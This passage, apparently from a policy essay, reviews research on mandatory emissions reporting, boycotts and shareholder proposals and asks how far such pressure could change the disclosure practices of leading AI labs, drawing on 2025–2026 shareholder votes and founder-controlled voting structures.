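- It covers only sites in Europe, so a company could have moved some of its emissions elsewhere.
- It covers only what a company emits directly. A factory that shuts its own power plant and buys electricity instead will appear to have improved.
- The same law made companies report on other environmental and social matters, which may also have influenced them.
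- It leaves out power stations, because the UK introduced a separate charge on their emissions in the same year.

Compulsory reporting has had similar effects in different fields. Downar and colleagues cite a study by Christensen and others, which found that mines became safer after an American law made mining companies include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. The companies had already been giving the same information to a public regulator. Downar and colleagues also cite a study which found that water and air pollution fell in Chinese cities where companies had to report on their social responsibility, but the companies also became less profitable.

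Voluntary reporting looks weaker. CDP sets no binding standards for what companies tell it, and nobody has to verify the answers. More than two-thirds of the British companies in Downar and colleagues' study were already taking part in CDP before 2013, yet the companies in the study still cut their emissions by an extra 8% once the law applied. Flammer found that shareholders can obtain disclosure, but thinks a legal requirement is probably more effective and suggests that long-term investors pursue both.

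*Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics* separates words from practices more directly, by comparing how American petroleum companies responded to two kinds of climate activism from 1982 to 2010. When activists testified at congressional hearings, companies tended to adopt new practices internally. When activists protested against the companies, the companies tended to work on their public image. Companies that faced more protest were also less likely to respond to the hearings. A likely reason for the difference is that a hearing may lead to a law, which companies can't satisfy with better public relations. Google's response to PauseAI's campaign looks similar to the oil companies' response to protests, since it gave a statement to a reporter and made no clear change to its rules, though it would be rash to apply a finding about oil companies directly to AI labs.

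### Which boycotted companies give in

In *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism*, King (2008) used newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to find out why only some companies concede. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation had already suffered and its sales were falling.

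OpenAI met the first two of these conditions in May 2024, when it backed down on its exit agreements. The third rarely applies to leading AI companies. Revenue at Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 15% in 2025, the year of the campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's share offering set a record despite *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

Media attention may also have less effect than it did in King's data. In 2017 the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reported that King had suggested companies might do better to "wait it out", because there were so many competing boycotts that the public could not follow any one of them for long. AI labs faced so many controversies in the autumn of 2026 that they too may have thought it sensible to wait.

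### Shareholder proposals about AI

Several companies that build or sell AI are publicly traded, so their investors can use the method that Flammer and colleagues studied. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, reports that the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Apple and IBM have also received some. The table adds results that Microsoft (2025) published after its December 2025 meeting and one result from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

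| Company and meeting | What shareholders asked for | Votes in favour | Same request a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on how it oversees the data used in AI | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | – |
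| Alphabet, June 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI for the board's audit committee | 3.7% | – |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | 20.1% |
| Amazon, 2026 | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% | – |

All of these proposals failed. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The proposals about data came back in nearly the same form in 2026, and support for them hardly changed from 2025. At least part of the latest fall must therefore come from a change in what shareholders were asking for. Glass Lewis observes that investors were especially reluctant to tell boards how to organise their oversight of AI.

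The proposals also address different dangers from those that concern most of the labs' critics. According to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, the data proposal at Alphabet asked for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from unethical or improper use of outside data. PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* records the complaint behind a similar proposal there, that the company had no public way to measure whether its data ethics efforts were succeeding. These requests are reasonable, but none of the ten proposals at Alphabet's 2026 meeting asked about the company's safety framework, its tests for dangerous capabilities or the conditions under which it would pause.

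Companies mostly replied that they already disclosed enough. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all gave this answer to the proposal on climate targets. Shareholders had asked how the companies would keep their existing promises given AI's growing demand for energy, and existing reports answer that question only if they cover the new demand.

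Alphabet made one change that resembles a concession. In October 2025 it created a Risk and Compliance Committee on its board, which met once that year, and in 2026 it cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a ballot proposal could be said to have influenced the company. The evidence for this is weak because Alphabet set up the committee eight months before the vote and could have had many other reasons.

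### Microsoft's human rights review

Microsoft published something closer to what its shareholders had wanted, though probably more because of journalists than shareholders. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that Microsoft's first review missed the Israeli military's misuse of its technology. A second review, which began only after press reports, found that the military had stored mass surveillance data about Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud.

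In December 2025, more than a quarter of votes supported the proposal for a report on whether Microsoft's human rights checks worked. Six months later, the company released a summary of the second review. The investors complain that the summary does not explain how Microsoft investigated, leaves out specific findings the company had promised to share, and sets no dates for the steps the company says it will take. If they are right, Microsoft answered part of the request and left out what outsiders would need to check the rest.

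The investors have refiled the proposal for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. This time the group holds shares worth more than $300 million, nearly four times as much as the previous year's group. That is still a tiny part of the company, but the increase suggests that larger investors have joined.

### Who controls the votes

Failed proposals can still influence managers, as the climate research shows, but they are easier to ignore at a company whose founders hold most of the votes. Through special shares that carry ten votes each, Alphabet's founders had 52.9% of the voting power at its 2026 meeting, and Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% at Meta's.

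*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how the votes would have gone without those shares, assuming that their owners always voted with the board. Support for the report on AI data would have risen from about 12% to 38%, and for the report on misinformation from 9% to 29%. Both would still have failed, so the founders' votes don't fully explain the defeats. However, support for a proposal to give every share one vote would have risen from 31% to about 96%.

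Anthropic's public shareholders have even less power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that, under the terms in the company's share offering filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a separate company, and they lose control only if fewer than three of them are in that company for 90 days. A safety proposal would fail if the founders opposed it, even if every outside investor voted for it.

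This arrangement also protects Anthropic from investors who want it to take more risks. The trustees are not allowed to own the company's stock directly, so they have less reason to put the share price first than the people who elect directors at most companies. But an investor who wants Anthropic to publish something has to persuade the founders or the trust, and cannot outvote them.

Shareholders may also find it harder to get a vote. For the 2026 season, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the commission is moving to give up federal oversight of such votes altogether. Microsoft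 has agreed to keep its shareholders' rights until the end of 2027 regardless, which is useful but is another voluntary commitment.

### How far AI labs resemble these companies

An average across hundreds of companies is a poor guide to what any one of them will do. The increase of about 5% in Flammer and colleagues' study could mean that a few companies disclosed much more and most ignored the request. There are only half a dozen leading AI labs, so a campaigner could find that all of them respond or that none do.

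AI safety also has no unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases an exception even among environmental and social issues, because companies can measure them physically, add different gases together and have someone else verify the result. The nearest equivalent may be a count of incidents, like the count of accidents in mines. But a mining accident is hard to dispute, whereas labs have to decide what counts as losing control of an agent. According to California's complaint, OpenAI published far fewer cases than it later admitted to. If a law made labs publish this count, the easiest way to lower it would be to define incidents more narrowly.

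Secrecy makes this worse. The researchers who studied the British law had verified emissions figures for each factory from before and after the law, so they did not have to take companies' word for them. Nobody has comparable records of how AI labs tested their models in 2022, and outside reviewers have only recently begun to see inside the labs.

The companies in the carbon study could also improve cheaply. Downar and colleagues calculate that even at a very high price of €100 per tonne, the median company would have paid about €10 million to cut its emissions by a tenth. AI labs could publish their test results at a similarly modest cost, but acting on a bad result may mean delaying a model while competitors release theirs. This gives a lab a stronger reason than a manufacturer to disclose a problem and carry on as before, so the 8% reduction in Britain probably overstates what disclosure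 alone would achieve at AI labs.
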